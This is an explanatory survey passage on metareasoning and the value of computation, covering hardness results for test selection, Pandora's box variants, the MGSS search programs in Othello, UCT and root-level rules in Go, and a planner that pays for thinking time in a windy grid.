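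Adding two more options turns this into a question of which test to run first. One option takes a single unit of the budget to test and is more likely to be worth 1 than all the items together, so it belongs in almost any good plan. The other takes the whole budget, and its chance of being worth 1 matches that of a plan whose items add up to the hiker's target. The program should start with the one-unit test if a load that reaches the target exists, and otherwise run the full-budget test.

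In these constructed problems, a wrong first test loses very little when the best load only just misses the target. If the values of the items add up to 100 and the best load falls one short, the loss is at most about half a per cent of the best possible utility. A program that ran only the cheap test would always get at least two thirds of the best possible utility, because the cheap test's chance is twice that of all the items combined. The reduction therefore shows that perfect choices are hard to calculate, but gives no reason to think that good ones are.

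### Identifying the state of the world

In the third problem, the system has only one thing to find out, but it can choose among tests whose results depend on each other. A robot stands at the edge of a gap in the floor, which is equally likely to be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. Climbing down a staircase is worth 2, and jumping across a hole is worth 1. A wrong guess would destroy the robot, so if it isn't certain what the gap is, it walks away, which is worth 0.

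The robot has three tests. Where two answers are possible, they are equally likely.

| Test | Staircase | Hole | Canyon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Am I inside a building? | yes or no | no | no |
| Does a dropped object hit the ground? | yes | yes or no | no |
| Can I walk around the gap? | yes or no | yes or no | no |

If the robot has time for only one test, it should check whether it is inside a building. If the gap is a staircase, this test has an even chance of returning yes, and a yes identifies the gap. The test is therefore worth 1/3 × 1/2 × 2 = 1/3. Neither of the other tests can identify the gap by itself, so each is worth nothing alone.

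With time for two tests, the robot should drop an object first. If it hears the object land, the gap is a staircase or a hole, and it checks whether it is inside a building. If it hears nothing, the gap is a hole or a canyon, and it checks whether it can walk around. It identifies a staircase half the time, as before, and also a hole a quarter of the time. This plan is worth 1/3 + 1/12 = 5/12. Any plan that starts with another test is worth at most 1/3, even one that starts with the best single test.

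A myopic controller gets this wrong because it gives the dropped object a value of zero. The object only helps decide which question to ask next, and a one-step estimate does not include that next question. In the sampling problem, the controller missed the value of repeating the same test.

Conitzer and Sandholm first show that the problem is NP-hard even if no test has a random answer. They start from the set-cover problem, which asks whether a given number of sets from a list can together include every element of a larger set. They turn each element into a worthless state of the world and add one state that is valuable to identify. If the world is in the valuable state, each test rules out the elements of one set. The program can identify that state only if its tests together rule out every element, which means the corresponding sets must form a cover.

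Random answers make the problem PSPACE-hard, which Conitzer and Sandholm consider their most significant result. The reduction starts from a game in which a player's choices alternate with random draws to set variables to true or false. The player wins if every clause in a list comes out true, and the question is whether the player can win at least half the time. Each move of the player becomes a choice between two tests, and the random draw that follows becomes the test's answer. Each clause becomes a possible state of the world, and a test and its answer rule out the clauses that the two settings make true. The program identifies the valuable state only if it rules out all the clauses. Extra states with very high utility force it to run the tests in the order of the game.

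Random answers also make a good plan hard to check. The plan for the newspaper was a short list of hours, but a plan for 30 tests with two possible answers each must include a response to every one of more than a billion sequences of answers.

The set-cover reduction also makes approximation hard. In the problems it constructs, a program that doesn't find a cover gets zero utility. Any fast method that guaranteed even 1% of the best possible utility would therefore have to find a cover whenever one existed, which is NP-hard. Much of this result depends on the rule that near-certainty is worth nothing and on the strict limit on tests. A standard greedy method, which always runs the test that rules out the most remaining elements, finds a cover if it can run enough tests beyond the minimum. With 100 elements, it never needs more than 5.6 times the minimum.

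### Guarantees short of the optimum

Conitzer and Sandholm write that they don't intend their results as an argument against metareasoning. The theorems concern the worst case, so a method may still be fast on nearly every problem that arises in practice. They also don't establish how hard metareasoning is compared with the reasoning it controls. Lin and colleagues later proved that the difference is only polynomial for one kind of planner. The open directions that Conitzer and Sandholm list include algorithms that are always fast and approximately optimal, and problems in which each computation reduces utility instead of counting toward a fixed limit.

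The economist Martin Weitzman had already solved one problem with prices. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, introduced Pandora's box and proved that the index rule is optimal for it. In symbols, the score $\tau_i$ of a box with contents $v_i$ and price $c_i$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\max(v_i - \tau_i,\, 0)] = c_i$$

Fu, Li and Liu (2022), in *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection*, give a short proof of optimality due to Kleinberg, Waggoner and Weyl. By the definition of the score, paying to open a box is equivalent, on average, to giving up whatever it contains above its score. We can therefore treat opening as free if we cap the contents of each box at its score. No policy can then do better than the expected value of the highest capped amount:

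$$\mathbb{E}\,\big[\max_i \,\min(v_i, \tau_i)\big]$$

The index rule reaches this limit. When a box's contents exceed its score, no unopened box has a higher score, so the rule takes that box and never loses the excess. In the example from Scully and Terenin, the open box holds 10, box 1 is capped at 12 and box 2 at 13. The formula gives 1/5 × 13 + 4/5 × (1/2 × 12 + 1/2 × 10) = 11.4, which is the value of the optimal plan.

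The resulting order can look odd. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) describes an example of Weitzman's in which the optimal policy opens box B before box A, even though A has a higher average value, a higher minimum, less variance and a lower price. A searcher who opened A first would still open B whatever A contained, so starting with A could never save her the price of opening B.

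Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, analyses the version in which the searcher may take a box without opening it, as in most metalevel problems. The argument about capped values then fails, because the searcher can receive the excess above a box's score without paying to open the box.

Fu and colleagues proved that finding the optimal policy for this version is NP-hard, so replacing the limit on computations with a penalty for each one doesn't make exact metareasoning easy. Their reduction starts from the partition problem, which is to decide whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. Each number becomes a box that holds 0, 1/2 or 1, and the only decision left is the order in which to open the boxes. An extra box separates those opened before it from those opened after it, and the best order makes these two groups as equal as possible.

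The optimal policy still has a simple form. Hedyeh Beyhaghi and Linda Cai showed in *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* that it needs only two phases, and Fu and colleagues showed the same independently. The searcher opens boxes in a fixed order, with one particular box in reserve. If she finds something good enough, she switches to Weitzman's rule for all the remaining boxes. Otherwise, she takes the reserve box unopened. Given an order, a computer can quickly calculate the thresholds and the policy's value. Finding the best order is the hard part, and 15 boxes have about 1.3 trillion possible orders.

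Simple plans come fairly close to the optimum. One is Weitzman's rule, and another is to take the box with the highest average value without opening it. The better of these two always gets at least half the optimum, because the optimal policy's payoff can be divided according to whether it ends with an unopened or an opened box. The first part is worth at most the highest average, and the second part, minus all the opening costs, is worth at most what Weitzman's rule earns. A better method is to pick one box in advance that the searcher may take but never open, and apply Weitzman's rule to the others. With 20 boxes there are 21 such plans, counting Weitzman's rule applied to all 20, and Beyhaghi and Cai show that the best of them gets at least 80% of the optimum.

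Both teams also found a *polynomial-time approximation scheme*, which finds a policy within any fixed percentage of the optimum, say 5% or 1%, in polynomial time. The problem can therefore be approximated to any fixed accuracy even though solving it exactly is NP-hard. But the exponent in the running time can grow as the acceptable loss shrinks. Beyhaghi and Cai's method may have to try many ways of rounding the values, and the number of ways is the number of boxes raised to such an exponent. The 80% rule is therefore probably more useful in practice.

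Some problems have a stronger kind of scheme, whose running time is also polynomial in the accuracy. *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives one for planning where a system makes several attempts and only the best counts. Choosing the exactly optimal action after a given history is still hard, and so is calculating the exact value of a given policy. The hardness proof depends on extremely small differences in value, as does Conitzer and Sandholm's proof for choosing a first test.

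Other variants of Pandora's box have weaker guarantees. *Optimal 4-Approximation for the Correlated Pandora's Problem* (2025) studies a searcher who minimises total cost when the boxes' contents are correlated. It guarantees a cost at most four times that of the best plan with a fixed opening order, and cites negative results about matching plans that can adapt their order. *Local hedging approximately solves Pandora's box problems with nonobligatory inspection* (2024) studies a searcher who may take several boxes and need not open them first. It uses randomisation to turn the problem into one where opening is compulsory, so methods based on the index rule work again.

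Deadlines can ruin Weitzman's rule completely. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A 1/2-Approximation for Pandora's Problem with Deadlines*, give an example with two boxes and one opening per round. With their variable set to 100, the numbers are as follows:

- Box 1 costs 0.99 to open and contains 100 with probability 1/100 and otherwise 1. The searcher can open it only in the first round. Its score is 1.
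- Box 2 costs 0.9899 to open and contains 100 with probability 1/100 and otherwise nothing. The searcher can open it in either round. Its score is 1.01.

Weitzman's rule opens box 2 first, earns 0.0101 on average and loses the chance to open box 1. Opening box 1 first earns 1. In Qin and colleagues' method, the searcher chooses in advance a set of boxes that can be opened in time, then accepts the first contents that pass a threshold. This always earns at least half the optimum, while the best earlier guarantee was about a quarter. But no method that fixes its order in advance can guarantee more than about 78% of the optimum, even if all the boxes have the same deadline.

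For some versions, no ordinary guarantee is possible. *Batched Pandora's Box* (Dughmi, Kalayci and colleagues, 2026) considers a searcher who opens several boxes at once and pays a set-up cost for each batch. One motivation is software that sends several queries to a language model in parallel and keeps the best answer. In one example, each batch costs 10 to set up and each box costs 1 to open. Box A contains 100 with probability 1/10 and otherwise nothing, and box B always contains 9. Opening A alone loses 1 on average and opening B alone loses 2. Opening both in one batch gains 6.1 on average, because the searcher can take the 9 from B when A is empty. A rule that values one box at a time would open neither.

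Dughmi and colleagues prove that when batches can be large, it is NP-hard even to tell whether any batch is worth opening. In their reduction, a batch makes a profit only if the whole numbers assigned to its boxes multiply to exactly a given target. Any method that guarantees a positive fraction of the optimum must find a profitable batch whenever one exists, so no fast method can offer that guarantee unless every problem in NP can be solved fast.

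They then relax the standard by discounting their own policy's costs. If the searcher can sample the same box repeatedly, as with repeated queries to one model, and only 63% of their policy's costs are counted, it does at least as well as the best policy does with its costs counted in full, apart from a small error. When all of its costs are counted, their policy may spend more on queries than the answers are worth.

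## One-step estimates in Othello and Go programs

Weitzman's rule assumes that a searcher opens separate boxes, but a game program searches a tree, where examining one position reveals further positions and can change the estimates of every position above it. There are far too many possible beliefs to work backwards through, so Russell and Wefald had a program recalculate a myopic estimate before every step of its search.

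They tested it on Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board and turning over each other's discs. The usual program for such a game builds a tree of moves and replies to a fixed depth. It scores the positions at the bottom, called leaves, with an evaluation function, a formula that estimates how good a position is. It then works up the tree, assuming that it will choose the highest score on its own turns and that the opponent will choose the lowest. *Alpha-beta search*, the standard method, gets the same answer as scoring every leaf but skips positions that can no longer affect the result.

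### The value of expanding a position

MGSS\*, the program of Russell and Wefald, had no fixed depth. At each step it picked one leaf, generated all the positions one move beyond it, and scored them. The formula for choosing the leaf also appears in Russell (2013), *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, a paper first presented in 1990. Let $\alpha$ be the value of the move that currently looks best. Let $p_{ij}(x)$ be the probability density for the value $x$ that some other move $i$ will have once the program has expanded leaf $j$. The expected benefit of that expansion, $S_j$, is

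$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta(S_j)] = \int_{\alpha}^{\infty} p_{ij}(x)\,(x-\alpha)\,dx$$

The integral covers only values above $\alpha$, because the program gains nothing unless the value of move $i$ rises above that of the current best move. It equals the probability that the expansion changes the preferred move, times the average gain if it does. For leaves under the current best move, the integral instead covers values below that of the second-best move, because expanding these leaves helps only if the best move's value falls below it.

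Suppose the favourite move is worth 10 and another move is worth 8. If the second move's value after expanding a leaf would be normally distributed with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 2, that move has a 16% chance of overtaking the favourite, and would then lead by 1.05 on average, so the expansion is worth about 0.17. With a standard deviation of 1, the expansion would be worth only 0.008, so a leaf with a fairly predictable score is hardly worth examining.

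The program subtracts a time penalty from each benefit, expands the leaf with the highest net value, and repeats. When no leaf has a positive net value, it plays the move that looks best. In *Rational partial state-graph search*, Frank credits Russell and Wefald with the first principled rule for deciding when to stop a game search.

### Positions that cannot change the move

Evaluating the integral for every leaf would be slow, so the program first discards leaves that can't change its choice. A move that isn't the favourite matters only if its value can rise. That value equals the lowest value among the opponent's replies, so raising any other reply has no effect. Raising the lowest reply lifts the move only as far as the next-lowest one. If the next-lowest reply is worth less than $\alpha$, the program can skip all the leaves under the lowest reply. Similar limits apply at every level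 between the leaf and the top of the tree.

Skipping leaves that fail these tests is harmless if the program will expand only one more leaf before moving, but can do a lot of harm if it has time for two. Suppose the favourite is worth 10, and the opponent has two replies to move B, each leading to a leaf scored 6. Expanding either leaf would change its score to 20 or -8, with equal probability. One expansion can't raise B above 6, because the opponent could still choose the other reply, so the program skips both leaves. But there is a one in four chance that both leaves would rise to 20, which would make B better than the favourite by 10. Expanding one leaf, and the second only if the first rises, therefore gains an average of 2.5 from an average of 1.5 expansions.

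This is the same failure as in the tornado example, and it is why Russell and Wefald themselves called the single-step assumption untenable in general. Frank writes that MGSS\* could search only until the tree reached "conspiracy depth 1", where changing any single leaf is not enough to change the choice at the top. The term comes from David McAllester's work on how many leaves would have to change together to change that choice. According to Frank, a later method by Eric Baum and Warren Smith also expanded the most valuable leaves first but dropped the single-step assumption, so it could continue past that point.

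MGSS\* made other simplifications too. It treated errors in the scores as normally distributed, and needed rough approximations to carry those distributions up the tree. After it stopped searching, it chose its move by ordinary minimax, the procedure described above, as if the leaf scores were correct.

### Examining one reply at a time

MGSS\* had to generate every successor of a leaf at once. Russell's revised program, MGSS2, can generate them one at a time, so if the first reply it examines refutes a move, it can skip the rest. But it must then assign a value to a position after examining only some of its successors.

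Russell assumes that the successors' scores are independent draws from a distribution with cumulative function $Q$. The lowest of $l$ unexamined scores is then at most $x$ with probability

$$1-(1-Q(x))^{l}$$

For example, a position might have ten replies, with scores scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the program has examined six and the lowest score is -1.7, there is about a one in six chance that at least one of the other four is lower. The program therefore values the position at about -1.77, slightly below the lowest score it has found.

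MGSS2 can also value several more successors of the same position as a group, using the highest benefit per successor. This resembles Frazier and Powell's remedy for the S-curve and lets the program look beyond a single unhelpful reply. It doesn't solve the problem with move B, where the program would have to expand two different positions.

The full formula passes the new score through a function for each level of the tree, and Russell found the resulting integral too awkward to tabulate for deep positions. The program keeps only the function that restricts the change most. The distribution $Q$ comes from statistics on how scores changed in Othello games.

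Russell played MGSS2 against alpha-beta search, with both programs using the same evaluation function. He adjusted the penalty for using time so that MGSS2 would play at least as well as its opponent.

| Depth of alpha-beta search | Wins, MGSS2 | Wins, alpha-beta | Nodes, MGSS2 | Nodes, alpha-beta |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 9,280 | 44,866 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 76,371 | 4,640,323 |

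MGSS2 needed about a fifth as many nodes (positions in the tree) as the shallow search and about a sixtieth as many as the deeper one. The win counts are much weaker evidence, because if two programs were equally strong, a given one would still win at least six games out of eight about one time in seven. Russell himself called the results preliminary.

Node counts also don't measure running time. Alpha-beta does very little work at each node besides scoring it, while MGSS2 has to estimate the value of its next steps. If MGSS2 took 60 times as long per node, it would lose its advantage at depth 6. Russell reports node counts but no running times. Frank makes the same point about MGSS\*, and adds that its running time grew faster than linearly with the size of the tree.

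Othello programmers mostly kept using alpha-beta. Logistello, which Buro describes in *Improving Heuristic Mini-Max Search by Supervised Learning*, beat the human world champion 6-0 in 1997. It combined alpha-beta with ProbCut, a statistical test that uses a shallow search to predict whether a deeper one would matter. The Chess Programming Wiki lists MGSS and MGSS\* as alternatives to alpha-beta and its variants, which dominate the field.

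### Why UCT is not a metalevel rule

Programs for Go took a different route. *Monte Carlo tree search* scores a leaf by playing a simulated game from it to the end, often with random moves, and recording the result. Each position on the path keeps an average of the results that passed through it. The program has to choose which leaf to simulate from next, and in 2006 Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári proposed a rule for this called UCT. Starting at the current position, it goes down the tree and at each position $s$ picks the move $a$ with the highest value of

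$$\hat{Q}(s,a) + k\,\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

Here $\hat{Q}(s,a)$ is the move's average result, $N(s)$ is the number of simulations through the position, $N(s,a)$ is the number of those that took the move, and $k$ is a constant that programmers usually set by experiment. The second term is a bonus for moves with few simulations.

UCT applies the UCB1 rule at every level of the tree. As Hay and colleagues point out, it therefore shares that rule's bias against options with low averages, which suits a gambler but not a program running simulations. If two moves win 70% and 50% of their simulations, UCT with $k = 1$ gives about 870 of the first 1,000 simulations to the better move and 130 to the other. The estimated difference between the moves then has a standard error of 4.7 percentage points, compared with 3.0 if each move had received 500 simulations.

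UCT also has no rule for stopping, since bandit algorithms are designed for trials that go on forever. It would use its whole computation budget even in a position with only one legal move, where no computation can affect the choice.

*Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) derives UCT from the value of computation in three successive approximations. The first is the myopic estimate. Second, at each level of the tree, the program considers only how the simulation affects the choice at the position it has reached, rather than the choice at the root (the top of the tree). Third, it replaces the expected improvement with an optimistic estimate of each move's value.

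The simplified estimate is quick to calculate, but it ignores how far apart the root moves are in value and how likely a change deep in the tree is to affect those values. It also ignores correlations between positions, as well as any later computations that a simulation makes possible.

### A hybrid rule for Go

Hay and colleagues replaced UCT at the root only. They had no reliable prior beliefs about Go positions, so they couldn't calculate the value of a simulation directly. They used Hoeffding's inequality instead, which limits how far an average is likely to be from the true value, whatever the distribution of results. For a move $i$ that isn't the leader, this gives an upper bound on the value of further simulations:

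$$\frac{2N(1-\bar{X}_\alpha)}{n_i}\,\exp\!\big(-1.37\,(\bar{X}_\alpha-\bar{X}_i)^2\,n_i\big)$$

The leader's average result is $\bar{X}_\alpha$, the other move's is $\bar{X}_i$, and $n_i$ is the number of simulations already run for that other move. The bound is high for moves with few simulations and an average close to the leader's. A similar formula covers the chance that the leader will fall behind.

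The variable $N$ is the number of simulations left, and the calculation assumes that they all go to one move. It therefore treats a long run of simulations as a single step, as the blinkered policy does, so it isn't strictly myopic. In a test with 25 slot machines and fixed budgets of 200 to 2,000 samples, rules based on such bounds always made considerably better choices than UCB1.

The program decides when to stop by dividing the bound by $N$ and comparing the result with a fixed cost per simulation. In the example with 870 and 130 simulations, the weaker move has a bound of about 3.7 millionths per simulation, and the leader's is practically zero. If the cost were one millionth, the program would simulate the weaker move about 20 more times and then stop, provided that move's average stayed near 50%.

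The program adds unused simulations to its budget for the next move, so in principle the cost of a simulation should equal the value of an extra one on that move. Hay and colleagues doubted that anyone could estimate this value accurately, and found a workable cost by experiment.

They added the rule to Pachi, a strong open-source Go program, and played this hybrid against Pachi's own UCT engine on a 9×9 board, with 1,000 games for each setting. Both versions could carry unused simulations forward. With a cost of one millionth and 10,000 simulations per move, the hybrid won 64% of its games, equivalent to a lead of about 100 points on the Elo rating scale. They chose the best cost using the same games, so the 64% may be slightly too high, but over 1,000 games the advantage is far too large to be luck.

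The advantage was greatest for intermediate budgets. With few simulations, stopping early led to badly chosen moves, and with many, the program already had enough, so saving some for later helped little. Because stopping early moved simulations to harder positions, the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of doing that from the benefit of choosing simulations well. The overhead was probably less of a problem than in Othello, because the root has at most 82 legal moves on this board, including a pass, and each needs only a short formula, whereas a simulation plays out a whole game.

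Hay and colleagues wrote that they had "no better proposal" than UCT for choosing simulations below the root. At the root, the program has to find the best move, so a simulation is useful if it might change that choice. Further down, the program has to estimate a position's value accurately enough to pass it up the tree. The accuracy required depends on the other moves at the root, and on whether a change in the value would still affect the root after all the choices in between. MGSS\* tracked those effects through a tree of fixed scores. In Monte Carlo search, the averages also drift, because UCT sends later simulations to better moves. The root calculation ignores this drift but worked well in practice.

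### Values for moves further down

Sezener and Dayan (2020) later tried to address this gap in *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS*. They start with two rooms, one with two boxes and one with five. Each box holds an unknown amount of money drawn from the same distribution. You enter one room, choose one box, and keep its contents. The rooms are equally good if you must choose the box blind, but the room with five is better if you can look inside the boxes after entering. If the amounts are spread evenly between 0 and 100, a box picked blind averages 50, while the best of two averages 67 and the best of five averages 83.

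The *static value* of an action assumes that the program will learn nothing more before it makes its next few choices. The *dynamic value* assumes that it will learn everything relevant in time for the choices after this one. If each action leads to a known state, and $Z_j$ is the total reward from ending up at leaf $j$, the two values are

$$\phi = \max_j \mathbb{E}[Z_j], \qquad \psi = \mathbb{E}\big[\max_j Z_j\big]$$

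A program that will do some thinking after its next action should value that action somewhere between its static and dynamic values. The value of a computation is the expected increase in the best action's value, static or dynamic.

This measure gives value to computations that older formulas missed. Suppose the program's highest-ranked action leads to a choice between rewards with means of 10 and 9, and a simulation could raise the second mean to 12. The simulation wouldn't change the next action, so a formula that only counts such changes gives it no value. Sezener and Dayan count it because it might improve the plan one step later. They show that a program using the older measure can therefore stop simulating too early, and prove that their own rules eventually find the best action if the program has unlimited simulations. Their implementation uses normally distributed beliefs, so a single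 result always has some chance, however small, of changing the plan, unlike in the selection problem with 25 options.

Both rules still choose one computation at a time. The dynamic value accounts for thinking the program will do after its next action, but not for several computations that would have to combine before that action. Sezener and Dayan considered searching over sequences of computations but decided against it because it would add another level of metareasoning, which would itself require computation.

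In the first test, the program moved through a branching tree towards one of 128 slot machines and could take at most 128 samples in total. When machines near each other in the tree had similar payoffs, the static rule beat UCT, the root-only rule of Hay and colleagues, and two Bayesian methods, partly because it could exploit the similarity and they couldn't. When payoffs were unrelated, the static rule tied with one of the Bayesian methods and beat the rest. The second test was peg solitaire on a four-by-four board with nine pegs. The static rule left the fewest pegs when the budget was small. With large budgets, the dynamic rule beat every method except Thompson sampling, which it tied. Thompson sampling picks moves using values drawn at random from their estimated probability distributions.

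The new rules were used only in the top levels of the tree, four in the first test and two in peg solitaire, and UCT made the choices below them. The results also compare methods by the number of simulations, which has the same problem as counting nodes in Othello. When leaf values are related, the computation needed to choose one simulation with the static rule grows slightly faster than the square of the number of leaves, and the dynamic rule is much harder to calculate. Sezener and Dayan say that the extra calculation may be worthwhile only when the simulations take a lot of computation.

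## A planner that pays for its thinking time

A drone that pauses to plan may drift or lose height unless it spends power on staying in place, whereas a Go position stays the same while a program runs its simulations. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, Kolobov et al., 2015) uses the drone as an example, along with a Mars rover in the path of a sandstorm. The longer the rover plans, the better its next move is likely to be, but computing uses power and the storm gets closer. The rover has to decide repeatedly whether to keep planning or move, because it can plan a little, drive a little and then plan again.

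### Pairing the world with the planner

Lin and colleagues start from an ordinary MDP, which they call the base problem. An agent must get from a start state to a goal, every action has a cost, and the best policy has the lowest expected total cost. One action is to do nothing but think. Depending on the problem, the agent may stay where it is while it thinks, or it may be moved, for example by a wave.

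In this model, the planning algorithm is a machine that passes through a fixed sequence of configurations. A configuration $\chi$ records the machine's entire memory and its place in the program. The agent can pause the machine at any configuration and read off a recommended action for the agent's current state $s$.

The second decision process, or meta-MDP, has pairs $(s,\chi)$ as its states, and the agent has two choices in each:

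- It can think. The planner then advances to its next configuration, and the world changes as it does when the agent does nothing.
- It can act. The agent then takes the action that $\chi$ recommends in $s$. The world changes, and the configuration stays the same.

This resembles the metalevel MDP defined earlier, with the configuration in place of the belief, but acting does not end the process. The planner here also has only one possible next step, so the agent can decide when to compute but not what to compute.

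### A polynomial bound and its limits

Lin and colleagues prove that solving the meta-MDP takes at most polynomially longer than running the planner on the base problem. They run the planner until it finishes, record every configuration it passes through, and pair each configuration with every state of the world. The pairs form an MDP of known size, which linear programming can solve in time polynomial in that size. A grid of 10,000 cells and a planner that takes a million steps would give ten billion pairs.

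They then explain that this doesn't help an agent that has to act, because the recipe begins by running the planner to the end. By that time the agent has solved the base problem and has nothing left to decide about planning. A recipe that avoids this may exist, but we can't count on one without further assumptions about the planner.

The theorem also assumes that the agent knows in advance which configuration will follow each one. Without that knowledge, the agent would have to learn the planner's behaviour by trial and error, which is even harder.

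Even with that knowledge, solving the meta-MDP takes noticeably longer than solving the base problem, and the world keeps changing during this calculation too. The agent must therefore decide how long to spend deciding how long to think. That is a third decision process, larger than the second, and the agent must again decide how long to spend solving it.

The bound is consistent with the proofs that metareasoning is NP-hard, such as those of Conitzer and Sandholm, because the results define the input differently. Lin and colleagues measure running time against the size of a *flat* description of the problem, which lists every state and the probability of every transition. Shperberg and colleagues, who proved that planning under deadlines is NP-hard, measure it against the size of a compact description.

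Suppose an agent has ten unfinished plans and 100 units of time. A compact description of the problem needs about 2,000 numbers, which give the chance that each plan is finished, and the chance that it has expired, after each unit of time. But a state of the corresponding MDP records how much time each plan has received so far, so there are about 47 trillion states. A method that is fast relative to the number of states can therefore still be far too slow relative to the size of the compact description.

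The planner in the theorem also avoids these combinations because it passes through its configurations in a single sequence. If the agent could choose which of ten plans to work on, it would need a separate configuration for every way of dividing its time among them.

### The cost of deciding how long to think

Horvitz and Breese (1990) had already included this extra layer in their equations in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*. They write the total time for a problem as

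$$t = t_e + t_m + t_{mm}$$

Here $t_e$ is the time spent on the problem itself and $t_m$ is the time spent on metareasoning. The last term, $t_{mm}$, is the time needed to decide how to divide the rest between the two, a calculation they call a "meta-metanalysis". They stop the regress by using a formula instead of a search, which keeps $t_{mm}$ small and constant.

In one of their examples, an answer is worth $1-e^{-kt}$ after $t$ seconds of computing, and each second of delay costs $c$. The best time to stop is then

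$$t^* = \frac{\ln(k/c)}{k}$$

With $k = 0.1$ and $c = 0.04$, the program should compute for 9.16 seconds, for a net value of 0.23. If the loss from each second of delay doubles, to $c = 0.08$, it should stop after 2.23 seconds, and the net value falls to 0.02. Horvitz and Breese allow 0.01 seconds for evaluating the formula, which reduces the net value by 0.0004 when $c = 0.04$. Working out whether to evaluate the formula would probably lose more value than it could save. Evaluating it takes so little time only because someone has already found out how quickly answers to such problems improve.

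Metareasoning can optimally take up a large share of the total time. Horvitz and Breese also model a program that can prepare before it starts, for instance by reformulating the problem, so that the main computation runs faster. Suppose it needs an answer worth 90% of the full value, $k$ starts at 0.1, and each second of preparation adds 0.05 to $k$. Without preparation, the program takes 23 seconds. The best plan is to prepare for 4.8 seconds and then compute for 6.8 seconds, which puts about two-fifths of the total time into metareasoning.

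In *Finding the Time to Think*, Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) call the regress the "paradox of planning-about-planning", and avoid it with a small neural network that chooses how long to search. Most of the computation for making this choice is done in training, and one pass through the trained network takes far less computation than the search it controls. In their version of Pac-Man, the ghosts keep moving while the program searches, and the program plays quick moves in the meantime. The network makes the program react at once when a ghost is close and search for up to four frames when the ghosts are far away. The program scored 2,370 with the network, compared with 2,149 with the best fixed search time.

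### A myopic rule built on shrinking bounds

Lin and colleagues wanted a method that needed no training. They define the value of computation as the difference between two expected total costs:

$$\mathrm{VOC}(s,\chi) = Q^*\big((s,\chi),\text{act}\big) - Q^*\big((s,\chi),\text{think}\big)$$

Each $Q^*$ is the expected cost of making that choice now and choosing optimally afterwards. The agent should think when the difference is positive. Computing the exact values is as hard as solving the meta-MDP, so Lin and colleagues use a myopic estimate. At each step, the agent only has to predict how one more cycle of planning would change its policy.

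This prediction comes from a planner called bounded real-time dynamic programming (BRTDP). It simulates trips to the goal to tighten lower and upper bounds on the cost of reaching the goal when starting with each action. With a suitable starting estimate, the upper bounds never rise. BRTDP recommends the action with the lowest upper bound, and the expected cost of its policy never exceeds that bound.

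The rule assumes that the next cycle will lower each upper bound by no more than the last cycle did. The more successful of its two versions also assumes that every bound will fall by the same fraction of its previous drop, with all fractions from 0 to 1 equally likely.

Suppose action A has an upper bound of 50, which fell by 2 in the last cycle, and action B has an upper bound of 52, which fell by 10. If the next falls are more than a quarter as large as the last ones, B's bound drops below A's, so there is a 75% chance that another cycle changes the agent's choice. After that cycle, the lower of the two bounds would average 46.75 and A's bound would average 49, so the expected benefit of thinking is 2.25. If the agent stays in place while it thinks, it should run another cycle as long as the cycle costs less than 2.25. When no possible fall would change the choice, the benefit is zero.

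Comparing every pair of the $|A|$ actions would take time proportional to $|A|^2$. The rule compares only the two actions with the lowest expected bounds, which it can find in one pass. It does this for each of the $K$ states the agent might be in after thinking, so its running time is proportional to $K|A|$.

Like other assumptions of diminishing returns, the assumption about falling bounds can make the agent stop thinking too early. If one cycle leaves the bounds unchanged, the agent predicts that the next cycle will too and stops, even if two or three more cycles would have revealed a better route.

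### Planning in the wind

Lin and colleagues tested the rule on a grid of 100 by 100 cells with the goal in the top right corner. In the basic test, the agent starts in the bottom right corner. It moves 11 cells at a time and the wind pushes it 10, so it advances one cell against the wind and 21 with it. The wind blows south in the column that connects the start to the goal and mostly north elsewhere. The agent's initial policy is to go straight up the column, which takes 99 moves. With a penalty of 11 per move, this policy's total penalty is 1,089, while the best policy's averages 103.9.

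Three further tests changed the conditions for thinking. In one, the penalty for thinking or moving is 100 in the starting cell and about a tenth of that elsewhere. In the other two, the wind moves the agent while it thinks. Helpful winds blow along the bottom row and up the right-hand column, but winds almost everywhere else push the agent west, away from the goal. The last test adds a helpful wind along the top row.

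To measure how much metareasoning could achieve in each test, Lin and colleagues divided the cost of the initial policy by the cost of the best policy for an agent whose planning adds no cost. This ratio is an upper bound on the possible improvement. They would have preferred to divide by the cost of optimal metareasoning, but nobody can calculate that in practice.

| Test | Initial policy | Best policy | Upper bound on improvement |
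| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic, with varying cost of thinking | 1,089 | 103.9 | 10.5 |
| Basic, with varying cost of acting | 767.3 | 68.1 | 11.3 |
| Expensive starting cell | 979 | 113.5 | 8.6 |
| Wind moves the thinking agent | 251.4 | 66 | 3.8 |
| The same, with wind along the top row | 119.4 | 66 | 1.8 |

They compared their rule with three simpler ways of deciding when to plan, running each method 1,000 times per condition. The first plans for a fixed number of cycles at the start and never again. The second plans with a fixed probability at every step. The third plans only when it has no record of how the bounds last changed. This third method is the new rule without its estimate of VOC.

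In the basic test, the rule beat every baseline at every combination of costs, even though the first two baselines used their best settings. Those settings varied with the costs, and an agent in a new environment wouldn't know them. The win over the third baseline showed that the estimate of VOC was useful. The version that treated falls in different bounds as independent did worse, probably because it overestimated the chance that one bound would drop sharply while another hardly moved.

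The planner using this rule also did well when thinking in the starting cell carried a high penalty. It thought there once, because it had no record of earlier changes, then moved away and did the rest of its planning where the penalty was lower. The baseline that could plan only at the start did very poorly.

When the wind moved the agent during thinking, the rule brought little improvement. Thinking very little worked best, and planning for one to three cycles at the start was nearly optimal. The rule did well in many runs, but sometimes the agent thought for too long and the wind carried it into a cell that the planner had never examined. The planner had no bounds for that cell, so the agent had to think for another cycle, during which the wind could carry it into another unexamined cell. A few such runs raised the average cost considerably.

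With the extra wind along the top row, an agent that had drifted west could still get back, and the rule did much better, even though this test had the lowest upper bound on improvement, 1.8. Lin and colleagues point out that the bound applies only to the starting cell, and that the extra wind made planning more useful in many other cells.

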